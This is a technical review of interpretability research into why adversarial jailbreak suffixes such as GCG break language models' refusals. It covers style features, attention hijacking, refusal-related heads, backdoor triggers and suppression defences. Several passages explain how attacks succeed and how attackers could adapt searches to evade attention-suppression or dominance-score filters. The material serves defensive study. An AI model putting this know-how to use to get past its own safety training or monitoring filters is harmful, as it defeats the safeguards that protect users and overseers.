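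These correlations may mostly reflect whether the jailbreak succeeded. The last hidden state determines the next token, so two inputs that lead to the same first word will tend to have similar states, whatever the reason. Llama2 refuses a harmful request with or without the Poem suffix, and the correlation of 0.95 between those two states is roughly what one would expect from the refusals alone. With the Structure suffix, the model starts a list, so its state no longer resembles the state before a refusal and presumably resembles the state that the suffix produces by itself. This would be true even if the suffix worked by some means other than outweighing the request. A useful control would be to make the model comply another way, such as by erasing the refusal direction, and see whether the correlation with the request falls just as far.

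Running the test on harmless prompts would also help. The Poem suffix does control the style of responses to those prompts, so a measure of dominance should detect it. No one has checked the language version of the test in a way comparable to Zhang and colleagues' blends of ordinary photos.

The two correlations also can't be read as shares of influence, because the state for the request and the state for the suffix can be correlated with each other. For Poem, the squares of the two correlations add up to 1.19. That sum could not exceed 1 if the two states were uncorrelated, and it implies a correlation between them of at least 0.25. Some of the 0.54 may therefore reflect this resemblance rather than the suffix's effect on the request.

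By this measure, GCG suffixes tuned to a single request outweigh that request almost as clearly as the Structure suffix does, unlike perturbations made for a single image. Either these suffixes often carry dominant features, or the measure mainly reflects the attack's success.

### Outliers in the hidden states

Another weakness of Pearson correlation is that a few extreme coordinates can determine it. The vectors (1, −1, 1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −1, −1, 0) have a correlation of 0. Appending 20 to both raises the correlation to about 0.99, although the first five coordinates are still uncorrelated. An outlier can also hide a relationship. Two copies of (1, −1, 1, −1, 0) have a correlation of 1, but appending 20 to one and 0 to the other lowers it to 0.11.

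Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, found outliers of this kind in some widely used word vectors. For such cases they recommended rank correlations, which replace each value with its rank from smallest to largest. For the six-number vectors above that correlate at 0.99, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.45. With thousands of coordinates, one outlier would hardly affect the rank correlation.

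Hidden states in language models have outliers too. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied GPT-2, BERT and two other older models and found that one to five dimensions in the later layers dominated cosine similarity, a close relative of Pearson correlation, but did not dominate the models' predictions. After they removed the top three dimensions from GPT-2's final layer, the new similarities accounted for only 23% of the variation in the original ones.

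Newer models differ in that last respect. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found 28 outlier dimensions in the last layer of Mistral-7B and 12 in that of Llama-3-8B. Setting those 12 to zero lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.2% to 41.8%. In most of the models they studied, which did not include Llama2, the outliers make common words such as "the" more likely. Two unrelated prompts could therefore have similar hidden states partly because the model favours common words after both.

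The plots in *Unleashing the Unseen*, which show the coordinates of one state against those of another, suggest that outliers are present. For the exclamation marks, one axis extends to 120 while the other three stay within about 8. The long axis is labelled as the combined state, but in the neighbouring plot the same state stays within 8. The labels are therefore probably swapped, and the outlier probably belongs to the exclamation marks on their own. In the Structure plots, the axes extend to about 40 for what is probably the combined state and 60 for the suffix. Nothing in the Poem plots goes much beyond 12. For comparison, the largest values that *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found in the final layers of Llama-3-8B were between 30 and 40.

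Outliers of that size probably would not produce the Structure result by themselves. Llama2-7B's hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, so a single one affects the correlation much less than in the toy vectors. If the 40 and the 60 fell on the same coordinate and all the other coordinates were unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.36 with a typical coordinate size of 1, and about 0.13 with a typical size of 2. Several shared outliers could push it higher, but reaching 0.78 would require many of them or very small typical values. The 0.78 may still be inflated. A rank correlation on the same states would show by how much, but the team did not report one.

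### Why a list works and a poem does not

The most likely explanation is that numbered points resemble the answers that harmful requests call for. Many AdvBench requests ask how to do something, and the natural answer is a series of steps. Besides numbering, the instructions for the Structure dataset asked for a neutral, informative tone, brief explanations and step-by-step instructions for any process. A suffix fitted to these replies may therefore carry something like "explain how this is done", which is much closer to compliance than a numbered layout is. The team suspects something similar. They found that a suffix fitted to harmful data also produced bullet points, which they attribute to the number of harmful prompts that involve step-by-step instructions.

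*A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) provides related evidence from a different method. It optimises suffixes on harmful requests to favour the tokens that set the format of an agreeing reply. On all three models tested, many of these suffixes each produced a single format whatever the question. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, one suffix always led to numbered steps and another to something laid out like a mathematical proof, so the format need not be a list. But a proof is also a sequence of steps, so it is unclear whether the proof format supports or weakens the resemblance explanation.

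The Structure suffix may break refusals because it fixes the first token of the reply. In the published examples, the Structure replies all begin with the number 1, whereas poems presumably begin with many different words. A suffix that makes "1" the most likely first token on every prompt has already displaced "I cannot", and since ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, that could explain most of the effect. The list would then matter only because it provides a fixed opening, as "Sure" does for GCG. To test this, an experimenter could fit one suffix to poems that all start with the same word and another to lists that follow a varied opening sentence. If the poem suffix now broke refusals and the list suffix no longer did, the opening would be the cause.

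The experiments test only two styles, so any difference between them could be the one that matters. Testing recipes, dialogues, legal prose, tables and numbered lists of facts without instructions would help narrow down which one. The range of models is also narrow, since all four are open models with seven or eight billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024.

The experiments lack two controls that would be easy to run. The first is a suffix fitted to ordinary Alpaca replies with no particular style, which would show how much of the effect comes from training on a thousand questions that all get an answer. The Poem suffix partly serves as this control for Llama2 and Llama3, since its training questions also all got answers and it still failed. It can't do so for Mistral and Vicuna, where both styles worked. The second control is a plain request to answer in numbered points. Llama2 would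 very likely follow it on harmless prompts. If it still refused harmful ones, the Structure suffix would have to contain something more than the style it was built from.

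## What attack suffixes carry: studies of outputs and internal representations

The Structure suffix shows that a harmless style can become an attack, but ordinary attacks may not work this way. A search optimized only to elicit harmful answers might find a suffix that carries a style, one that pushes the model towards harm more directly, or one whose effect nobody can describe. To find out, researchers have examined the replies that attack suffixes produce on harmless prompts and the changes the suffixes cause inside the model.

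### Suffixes fitted to harmful answers

The second experiment in *Unleashing the Unseen* applied the same extraction method to 1,000 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which makes the method a universal attack. On Llama2-7B, its best token suffix had an attack success rate of 77.8%, compared with 76.7% for the best of 1,000 GCG suffixes. Its best embedding suffix reached 100%.

The team then added these suffixes to harmless prompts and looked for common features in the replies. Several suffixes had a recognisable effect. When one was added to a request for three tips for staying healthy, the model replied with a program in BASIC, an old programming language, with the advice in PRINT statements. Another suffix made the model repeat itself, another made it use bullet points, and another sometimes made it write stories.

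| Style | Suffix type | Style induction | ASR | Correlation with request alone | Correlation with suffix alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullet points | token | 78–79% | 77.8% | not reported | not reported |
| BASIC program | embedding | 54–63% | about 90% | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Repetition | embedding | 54–63% | about 90% | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Story-telling | embedding | 24–29% | 93.5% | not reported | not reported |

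The team picked these examples by hand. They acknowledge that some suffixes had no visible effect on style, either because those suffixes carry no feature or because nobody recognised it. They don't say how many suffixes they examined or how many had a visible effect. This matters because anyone who reads the outputs of enough suffixes will find a few whose outputs share a quirk.

The criteria were also loose. GPT-4-turbo counted a reply as story-telling if it narrated a story or gave a location for one, and as BASIC if any of its content or style related to BASIC programming. One of the published BASIC examples is in Python. There is also no figure for how often the model shows these styles without a suffix. For BASIC it must be close to zero, but chat models often use bullet points, so the suffix probably doesn't account for all of the 78%.

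The repetition may be a malfunction rather than a style. The published examples contain broken English, such as "Stay is to drink plenty of water", and language models often repeat themselves when something goes wrong. A suffix that merely damaged the model's processing could also cause repetition.

The story-telling suffix is the hardest one to reconcile with the hypothesis. It produced stories on fewer than three in ten harmless prompts but broke refusals on 93.5% of harmful requests. The team did not measure how often the replies to harmful requests contained stories. Unless stories were far more common there, most of the successful attacks produced no story, and the suffix must have worked in some other way. One could test this by sorting the replies to harmful requests by whether they show the style. If the style defeats the refusal, the attack should mostly fail where the style is missing.

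The team also ran their correlation test on the BASIC and repetition suffixes, and both outweighed the request more clearly than the Structure suffix did. (The plot caption swaps the two labels, but the plots match the text.) The team concludes that features taken from harmful data dominate more strongly and therefore make better attacks. Their own figures don't support the claim about better attacks, since the Structure suffix, from harmless data, succeeded on 99.4% of requests with Llama2. If the tests used the same model, this mismatch also suggests that the correlations reflect something besides the attack's success, perhaps how unusual the opening of the reply is.

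None of these styles came from GCG. The extraction method fits a suffix to whole answers, so it is more likely to capture an answer's style than GCG, which fits one only to the opening words.

### Shifts towards harm-related concepts

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, studied GCG suffixes directly and found a shift towards harm. They first built a dictionary of 1,036 concepts, each defined by contrast with an opposite, such as comforting versus tormenting. For each concept, two language models wrote pairs of stories with the same characters and setting, one showing the concept and the other its opposite. The average difference in activations between the two sets of stories gave a direction for the concept. To check that each direction represented its named concept, the researchers used it to find examples of that concept in real conversations and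 web pages.

They then ran a faster version of GCG against three open models with eight or nine billion parameters and compared each model's state at the last template token with and without the suffix. The concepts that shifted most included producing harmful content, gaming a preference model, pursuing proxy objectives and disclosing secrets. On Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher, which is similar to acting on a gibberish suffix.

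To test whether these directions affect the attack, the researchers shifted the model's activations in the opposite direction during attacks. The average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.527 to 0.079 on Qwen3-8B and from 0.340 to 0.201 on Llama-3.1-8B. Shifting activations in random directions lowered the scores to 0.377 and 0.332, so disturbance alone could account for about a third of the drop on Qwen3-8B but very little of the drop on Llama. The model still refused less than 1% of harmless prompts.

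This is weak evidence against the idea that suffixes carry harmless styles, because the dictionary could hardly have detected one. The researchers chose concepts that matter for AI safety, and few of their 148 classes concern style. If a suffix carried a style such as numbered points, the measurement would still have picked out the nearest safety concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a strong reading can come from a neighbouring or correlated direction.

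Measuring at the last template token raises the same doubt as in the correlation test. The model is about to refuse or comply at that point, so the shift may reflect the attack's success rather than the suffix's content. Adding the same suffixes to harmless prompts would help separate these explanations. If the harm-related concepts still shifted, the suffix itself would have to be the source.

*Between the Bars*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that jailbreaks found with gradients are very unlike the text a model normally handles, even when compared with baseline prompts of very similar meaning. It also reports that these jailbreaks change the model's activations in a structured way, and that methods that use no labels can separate the attacked prompts from the baselines. The paper calls such jailbreaks "bugs" that induce "features". The results are only slight evidence for this description,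 since strange text would probably look different inside the model whatever its effect. But the distinction between a suffix and its effect is useful, because a string with no meaning of its own could still cause a meaningful change.

### How much jailbreaks have in common

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found considerable overlap in how different types of jailbreak change a model's activations. A change common to all jailbreaks would reveal little about suffixes in particular. The researchers collected 26 types, including role-play, requests for poems and GCG suffixes. For each type that worked on a given model, they ran 282 requests with and without the jailbreak and averaged the difference in activations at the last token of the instruction to get a "jailbreak vector". On the four models easiest to attack, the vectors for different types had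 average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. A vector for happiness and one for a failed jailbreak were much less similar to the rest.

They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations during attacks that had worked. The GCG vector came from suffixes tuned to individual requests, but subtracting it stopped all of these attacks on three models, including attacks written in plain language. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left 57% to 66% of them working. On one of the three models, Qwen1.5 14B, subtracting jailbreak vectors also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by up to 16 percentage points, so part of the effect there may come from general damage to the model. The two Vicuna models lost less than three points.

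Much of what the vectors share seems to be a weaker representation of the request as harmful. Ball and colleagues built a harmfulness vector by comparing harmful requests with harmless versions that kept most of the wording. On most models, successful jailbreaks reduced activations along this vector. Removing that component from the jailbreak vectors made them much worse at stopping attacks. On Vicuna 13B, the share of attacks that still worked after the subtraction rose from 2% to 48%.

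Harmfulness can't be the whole explanation, though. On MPT-7B, removing the harmfulness component made almost no difference. The size of the reduction also did not predict which jailbreaks worked best, and removing the component barely reduced the similarity between jailbreak vectors.

Ball and colleagues found a weaker representation of harm, whereas GCG suffixes shifted activations towards harm in the concept-vector study. The two teams measured different things. Ball and colleagues' vector distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, while many of the concepts that shifted in the concept-vector study describe harmful conduct. A model could show both changes if it no longer classifies a request as harmful and is about to write a harmful answer.

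Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about overlap. They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 attack methods, then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict which attempts would succeed using only the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. When the training data covered every method, accuracy was at least 70% on all five models and above 80% on three. The researchers then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Accuracy on the held-out method was often worse than guessing, and the average was typically below 70%. Probes did consistently better only on a Mistral model that, according to the team, had no safety fine-tuning.

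They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features. Changing activations to shift the predictions of their non-linear probes made models more or less likely to comply, which shows that the features the probes had learned affect behaviour. But they note that a universal feature could exist and be too complex for their probes to find.

Both results can be true because the studies asked different questions. Ball and colleagues asked whether successful jailbreaks have something in common, while Kirch and colleagues asked whether the same signs separate success from failure across methods. Every jailbreak could depend on a shared component, so that subtracting it stops attacks, even if its size doesn't predict which attempts will succeed. Kirch and colleagues' probe study used model-agnostic attacks, which exclude suffixes tuned to the model under test, so its findings apply to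 GCG only by analogy.

Some overlap is inevitable, because every successful jailbreak turns a refusal into an answer. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) ran a small test that bears on how much of the overlap this explains. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that either of two trigger strings made it answer harmful requests, a planted weakness called a backdoor. They then measured how adding each trigger, or a GCG suffix instead, changed the activations at the last token. To control for differences in output, they kept only the 16 prompts on which all three produced answers with closely matching meanings.

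The two triggers caused changes inside the model that resembled each other more than either resembled the change caused by GCG, especially in the middle and later layers. So the content of the answer does not fully determine what happens inside the model, and GCG seems to produce a similar answer through a somewhat different internal process from a trained trigger. But 16 prompts, one model and one pair of triggers are limited evidence. Both triggers also came from the same fine-tuning run with the same goal, so some similarity was likely. The test doesn't identify what is distinctive about GCG's process, whether a style or something else.

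### Instructions and surface patterns

Researchers can also find out what a suffix carries by taking it apart. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) did this in *FlipJev* with suffixes for Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a document by assigning a probability to each possible answer. Jev writes no text, so an attacker cannot aim for an affirmative opening. Instead, the search edits the suffix's words and keeps the edits that raise the probability of the wrong answer.

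For each of nine datasets, the researchers used ten documents to find one suffix that would turn a correct "yes" into "no". Some of these suffixes also worked well on other datasets. One suffix, found on scientific papers with a question about computer science, flipped 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets with different questions. But across all pairs of datasets, the suffixes flipped only 18% of answers on average.

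They then tested whether Jev was following the suffixes as instructions or reacting to a particular arrangement of words, regardless of its meaning. They altered the suffixes or the question to Jev and counted how many answers on unseen documents still flipped.

| Change | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46% |
| Swap the word for the wrong answer with its opposite | 3% |
| Delete that word | 0% |
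| Shuffle the tokens | 0% |
| Tell Jev to ignore instructions in the document | 59% |

The swapping and shuffling tests are weaker evidence for a surface pattern than Liu and colleagues suggest. An instruction to answer "no" would also stop working if the "no" were changed to "yes" or its words were shuffled. The tests mainly show that the effect depends on the exact words and their order.

Telling Jev to ignore instructions is a better test, and the results varied by dataset. On four datasets, the number of flipped answers fell from 42 to 7, as expected if those suffixes worked partly as instructions. On the other five, it rose from 80 to 148 out of 150. The researchers attribute the rise to words that the added instruction shares with the suffixes and that seem to complete the pattern. When they deleted one of those words from the suffixes, the attack stopped working on three of the five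 datasets under the plain question. It still flipped most answers when the added instruction supplied the word.

Two other results count against the instruction-following explanation. When the researchers asked the question as a choice between named options, Jev answered correctly on all 150 documents with the same five suffixes, although an instruction in the document should have affected both forms of the question. Plain commands to give the wrong answer, along with other standard tricks, failed in all 10,240 tests on emails. For these five suffixes, a surface pattern is clearly the better explanation.

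Meaning still mattered in another task, where Jev judged whether an AI agent had acted safely. The search produced a garbled reviewer's note saying that someone had checked the agent's actions and found no harm. The note changed the verdict on 9 of 30 unseen cases, while neutral text of the same length barely changed the scores. The search had started from a readable note of this kind, so it may have kept a meaning the researchers supplied. Even so, the same model was vulnerable to both kinds of suffix.

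Jev is too different from a chat model for these results to show how GCG works. They do show that a suffix can have a consistent effect on many inputs without carrying anything like a style of reply. An experimenter could test GCG suffixes similarly, by deleting one token at a time and measuring both the ASR and the style of replies to harmless prompts. If the style breaks refusals, the ASR and the style should depend on the same tokens.

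### Style, harm or neither

A harmless style and a harm-related shift are compatible because they describe different stages of an attack. A suffix could carry a style such as numbered points, and the model's state could then shift towards producing harmful content, because a numbered answer to a harmful request is harmful. Measurements at the last template token would detect the shift whether or not a style had caused it.

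The harm-related shift is the best supported of the three interpretations. It appears with GCG suffixes on three models, and counteracting it weakens the attack on both models with published scores. But it is also the least informative, because almost any theory of jailbreaks would predict something like it.

The idea that suffixes carry a harmless style would explain more, but there is less evidence for it. The bullet-point and BASIC suffixes are plausible examples, but the repetition suffix may cause a malfunction instead, and the story-telling suffix breaks refusals far more often than it produces stories. All four came from a method that favours whole styles of answer. Some attack suffixes probably work mainly through a style and many probably do not, but a handful of chosen examples is not enough to estimate the proportions.

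The possibility that many suffixes carry no nameable feature is harder to test, since researchers may miss a feature if they don't think of the right name for it. They could avoid the need for names by taking a random sample of attack suffixes, collecting the replies they produce on harmless prompts, and training a classifier to identify which suffix produced each reply. If the classifier did no better than chance, any feature in those suffixes would have no detectable effect on harmless replies. If it succeeded, and the suffixes it identified most easily also worked on the largest number of harmful requests, that would support the features hypothesis even if nobody could describe how the replies differed.

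## Interventions on attention from the suffix to the chat template

Measurements at the last template token can't separate how a suffix works from whether it succeeds. Researchers can avoid this problem by altering the model's processing while it runs and checking whether the attack still succeeds. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this for GCG by blocking, copying and scaling down the information that attention brings to the template tokens. Each change strongly affected whether attacks worked.

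Ben-Tov and colleagues' 2025 text covers three open models: Gemma2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama3.1-8B. They published the final version in a computational linguistics journal in 2026. The security company Promptfoo has an entry on the paper in its attack database, *Universal Suffix Attention Hijack*, which lists two more models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and with 32 billion parameters. Promptfoo gives no separate results for them, so the figures below are from the 2025 text and concern small models attacked with GCG.

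### Blocking attention to the suffix

Each token can normally attend to every token before it. Attention knockout sets chosen attention weights to zero, so that one part of the sequence can no longer attend to another. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to each later part of the sequence. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the chat template tokens, the model almost always refused.

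That result nearly follows from how these models work. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the suffix can't affect the request before it. If the template tokens also can't attend to the suffix in any layer, the last one ends up in almost the same state as it would without the suffix. A model that refuses the request alone should therefore still refuse.

The researchers also ran a more informative version of the experiment, in which they began the reply with an affirmative phrase and let the model continue. The model usually refused even though the suffix could still influence everything it wrote next, because the tokens of the reply come after the suffix and can attend to it directly.

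An affirmative opening usually wasn't enough for a jailbreak once the template tokens could no longer attend to the suffix, so GCG suffixes seem to do more than produce the word "Sure". This doesn't conflict with Qi and colleagues' result, since the start of a real harmful answer makes a model more likely to continue with one than an affirmative phrase does. The reply's tokens also attend to the template tokens, so a plausible explanation is that the template tokens store information from the suffix and make it available for the rest of the reply.

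### Copying attention outputs into failed attacks

Knockout shows that attacks need this route. To test whether the information that reaches the template tokens is also enough to make an attack succeed, Ben-Tov and colleagues used patching, which copies values from one run of a model into another. They formed 300 pairs, each with one successful and one failed attack. During the failed attack, they replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens with those from the successful one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

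Part of this result also follows from the architecture. A template token starts from the same embedding in both runs, and only attention can then make the runs differ. If the copy covers every layer, the template tokens end up in the same state as in the successful attack, so the model must give the same probabilities for the first word. What happens after the first word remains an open question, because later words also depend on the original prompt, including the suffix that failed.

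With the template tokens in the state of a successful attack, the model usually went on to comply. The copied opening is probably not the whole reason, because in the knockout experiment, where the template tokens had no information from the suffix, the model usually refused despite an affirmative opening. The two experiments used different samples, but together they suggest that the state of the template tokens affects the reply well beyond its first words.

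This also helps explain why the model still answers the request even if the suffix outweighs it. The suffix only has to outweigh the request at the template tokens. Once the reply has begun, its tokens can attend to the request directly and get the topic from it.

Patching doesn't measure how much of the copied output came from the suffix. The output at a template token combines contributions from the request, the suffix, the template tokens and anything before the request. The features hypothesis predicts that the suffix contributes more than the request. Testing this requires separating the output into the contributions from each source.

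### The dominance score

Attention output is a sum, so it can be split exactly. Take the last template token, $j$, in one layer $\ell$. For any part $S$ of the prompt, such as the request or the suffix, add up the contributions of its tokens over all attention heads:

$$a_S = \sum_{i \in S}\sum_h A_{j,i}^{(\ell,h)}\, X_i^{(\ell-1)}\, W^{(\ell,h)}$$

The full attention output $a$ is the sum of these vectors over all parts of the prompt. The dominance score of a part is the length of its contribution along the direction of $a$, as a fraction of the length of $a$:

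$$D_S = \frac{a_S \cdot a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the parts add up to 1, because the numerators add up to $a \cdot a$.

Suppose there are only two parts, the request and the suffix, and the vectors have two dimensions. The request contributes (1, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 4), so the total is (4, 4), with a squared length of 32. The request's dot product with the total is 4 and the suffix's is 28. Dividing each by 32 gives dominance scores of 0.125 for the request and 0.875 for the suffix.

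The contributions above could arise even if the two parts received equal attention. With a weight of 0.5 on each, the transformed vectors would be (2, 0) and (6, 8). A measure based on attention weights alone would score the two parts equally. Weights could be especially misleading here because, according to *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, suffix tokens tend to draw disproportionate attention from later tokens.

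"Share" is a slightly loose description of the score, because a part that opposes the total has a negative score. If the request contributed (−1, 0) instead, the total would be (2, 4), and the scores would be −0.1 for the request and 1.1 for the suffix.

A bigger limitation is that the score measures the size of a contribution, not its content. Rotating every vector in the example by 90 degrees changes the request's contribution to (0, 1) and the suffix's to (−4, 3), but the scores are still 0.125 and 0.875. If one direction in the model's activations led to refusal and another to compliance, a suffix that wrote strongly in either direction could get the same score. A high score therefore shows that the suffix determines most of what attention writes to the template token, but doesn't identify the content.

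### GCG suffixes and ordinary text

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with other text in the same position: random strings, pointless text, plain instructions about style, and prompt injections, which are commands meant to divert a model from its task. GCG suffixes had dominance scores more than 1.5 times as high as those of the other texts, and the request's score shrank. The researchers call this abnormally high dominance "hijacking" and found more of it in suffixes that work on more requests.

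The scores must add up to 1, so a larger score for the suffix reduces something else. That reduction could have come entirely from the template tokens' own contributions, so the constraint alone doesn't explain why the request's score fell. The features hypothesis predicts this fall. The random strings also rule out the explanation that any gibberish after the request would dominate.

The result for style instructions is some evidence against the idea that suffixes work by carrying a style. Chat models generally follow a plain instruction to answer in a given format, so information about the format must reach the reply, yet these instructions did not dominate the template tokens as GCG suffixes did. A string can evidently control the style of a reply without dominating those tokens. Similarly, the Poem suffix in *Unleashing the Unseen* controlled style on Llama2 but hardly ever broke a refusal.

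The style account could still hold in a narrower form. An optimised suffix may convey "numbered points" much more strongly than a sentence that asks for them, and that strength may prevent the refusal. The style would then describe the replies without explaining why the model complied. Alternatively, the Structure suffix may carry something other than layout, which a plain style instruction lacks.

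Dominance scores for the Structure and Poem suffixes would help to choose between these explanations. If both suffixes hijacked the template tokens on harmful requests, hijacking alone would not be enough for a jailbreak, and the content of the suffix's contribution would also have to matter. If only the Structure suffix did, the two suffixes would differ in a kind of strength that the style induction rate doesn't measure.

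### Less attention to the request

In a separate study, *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) found a similar shift in somewhat larger models. They ran GCG on 100 harmful requests against four models with seven to nine billion parameters. For every head in every layer, they divided the last input token's attention to the request during the attack by its attention to the request when the request was given alone. They called this ratio the attention rate.

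On Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate was about 0.8 at the start of the search and about 0.3 at the end. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so the extra text can explain the fall from 1 to 0.8 but not the further fall to 0.3. The rate also fell on the other three models.

Hu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in two attacks that don't use gibberish suffixes. AutoDAN builds a readable prompt around the request, and many-shot jailbreaking puts a long series of example conversations before it. They replaced random portions of the added text in finished jailbreaks with the letter "x", varying how much they replaced. When more of the added text remained, attacks succeeded more often and attention to the request fell.

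The fall in attention also occurs with other attacks, so it reveals little about suffixes in particular. Cause and effect are also unclear, because a model might attend more to the harmful words as a result of being about to refuse. And the rate counts only attention weights, so it can't show how much the request contributed to the output. Researchers can avoid the last two problems by changing the contributions and then examining the replies.

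### Shrinking the largest contributions

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran such an experiment and present it as a possible defence. Their method ranks all the vectors that attention carries from the user's input to the template tokens, one for each combination of layer, head, input token and template token, and scales down the top 1%. Promptfoo says the ranking is based on attention scores and gives scaling to a tenth of the original size as an example.

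A model with 26 layers of 8 heads produces 41,600 of these vectors for 40 input tokens and 5 template tokens, and the method would shrink 416 of them. It needs no further training, and it can be applied without locating the start of the suffix because it treats all of the user's input alike.

The attack success rate fell from 60% to 9%, 16% and 24% on the three models. The researchers' sampling of the test prompts fixed the starting rate at 60%, so that figure doesn't measure the strength of GCG. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by one point at most, so the method did not work by making the models generally incompetent. However, MMLU is multiple-choice and would probably miss damage to longer answers.

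The suppression result is the best evidence that the size of the contributions matters. Knockout removes all of the suffix's influence on the template tokens, while suppression leaves most of the vectors unchanged and shrinks the rest without changing their direction. Shrinking these few large contributions restored many refusals, which would be unexpected if they were only a by-product of the attack.

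But GCG suffixes may simply be fragile. Hu and colleagues also made jailbreaks less successful with Attention Sharpening, a defence that does almost the opposite of suppression. It divides the attention scores for prompt tokens by a number below 1 before converting them to weights, which makes the largest weights even larger while keeping the prompt's total attention the same.

Hu and colleagues suggest that sharpening works either because the extra attention goes to the request and the model notices the harm, or because it goes to the text around the request and the model may lose track of what the user wanted and write something harmless. In the second case, the attack would fail because the added text dominates too much. Suppression applies only at the template tokens, while sharpening applies throughout the reply, so they are not exact opposites. Still, if disturbing attention in either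 direction stops attacks, some of the drop under suppression could come from the disturbance itself. Shrinking a random 1% of vectors with the same total size would be a good control.

A second reason for caution is that attackers could adapt. The suffixes in this test came from searches on undefended models. Nothing in those searches penalised large contributions, so the resulting suffixes could depend on the same contributions that the method later suppressed. An attacker who knew about the defence could run GCG on the model with suppression switched on, and the search would then keep any suffixes that still worked.

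The 1% limit suggests that such a suffix might have many small contributions instead of a few large ones. Suppose all of a suffix's contributions point the same way, and suppression scales four of them down to a tenth. A suffix with five contributions of size 2 starts with a total of 10 and keeps 2.8. A suffix with fifty contributions of size 0.2 also starts with 10 but keeps 9.28. Whether GCG could find such a suffix would have to be tested, but the attacks that still worked on 9% to 24% of the prompts show that some suffixes can work without their largest contributions at full size.

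Attackers may also not need the model to attend heavily to the suffix. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) describes an earlier method, Attention Eclipse, that raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B to 91.2%, partly by weakening attention to the suffix. Promptfoo's entry mentions another use of hijacking, a filter that blocks prompts with unusually high dominance scores in about 2% of the attention heads. An attacker could try to evade this filter in the same way, by making the search keep the dominance score low too.

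### Heads that lose the refusal signal and heads that keep it

The dominance score adds up contributions from all heads, regardless of what they contain. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) measured how far each head's output pushes towards refusal. They computed the refusal direction in a middle layer by the same method as Arditi and colleagues, then traced it backwards through the matrices that transform each head's contribution to get a version of the direction for each earlier head. A head's score is the size of its output along its version of the direction at the end of the instruction.

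They needed harmful requests that a model refused without an attack but answered under one. They obtained 378 such pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from about 10,000 attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and a method in which another model rewrites the prompt. They then selected attention heads whose scores clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones and checked how the attacks affected those heads.

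Most of these heads kept roughly the same scores under attack. On Llama-3, 80 stayed roughly the same, 21 scored clearly lower and 17 scored clearly higher. On Llama-2, the numbers were 43, 20 and 19. Yin and colleagues call the heads with lower scores adversarially compromised heads and those with higher scores safety-aligned heads. More than 60% of the compromised heads were in the first four layers, while the safety-aligned heads were mostly in the middle layers.

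To test whether the compromised heads matter, the researchers gave the models harmful requests without an attack and pushed the output of these heads away from refusal. They did the same to randomly chosen heads as a control.

| Model | Eight compromised heads | All compromised heads | Random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.0% | 99.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 81.6% | 83.7% | 10.2% |

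The figures are attack success rates, which were about zero without the intervention. Pushing against refusal unsurprisingly reduces it, since erasing the refusal direction everywhere does the same. The new finding is that intervening on the right eight heads is enough. Yin and colleagues say that this is one sufficient way to cause a jailbreak, and that real attacks may use others.

They also divided each head's score among the input tokens, much as the dominance score divides up the attention output. The tokens of the harmful request contributed about equally to the scores of both types of head. The difference came from the text added by the attack, whose median contribution was about −1.5 in the compromised heads and +1.5 in the safety-aligned ones, in units of the normal variation on harmless prompts.

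Some of that contrast comes from the definitions, because the researchers sorted the heads by whether an attack lowered or raised their scores. In the compromised heads, the scores fell mainly because the added text itself pushed against refusal, rather than because it diverted attention from the request. This result adds information that the dominance score leaves out. It also suggests that a suffix with a high dominance score need not have the same effect in every head, since the same added text pushed towards refusal in other heads.

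Yin and colleagues interpret the safety-aligned heads as evidence that the model still represents the request as harmful when the attack succeeds. However, their attribution traces the higher scores in these heads to the attack's text, not the request, so the heads may be responding to something suspicious in the attack. The distinction hardly matters for a filter, but it matters for their claim about how the model represents the request.

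The surviving signal is also weaker than it would be without an attack. In the middle layers of Llama-2, average activation was 0.397 for plain harmful requests and 0.222 under attack, or 56% of the original level. On Llama-3, the figure was 72%. Suppressing the safety-aligned heads lowered the remaining activation by another 18% on Llama-2 and 14% on Llama-3, so these heads are only one of its sources. The signal's partial decline under attack is compatible with Ball and colleagues' finding that successful jailbreaks weaken a model's representation of harmfulness.

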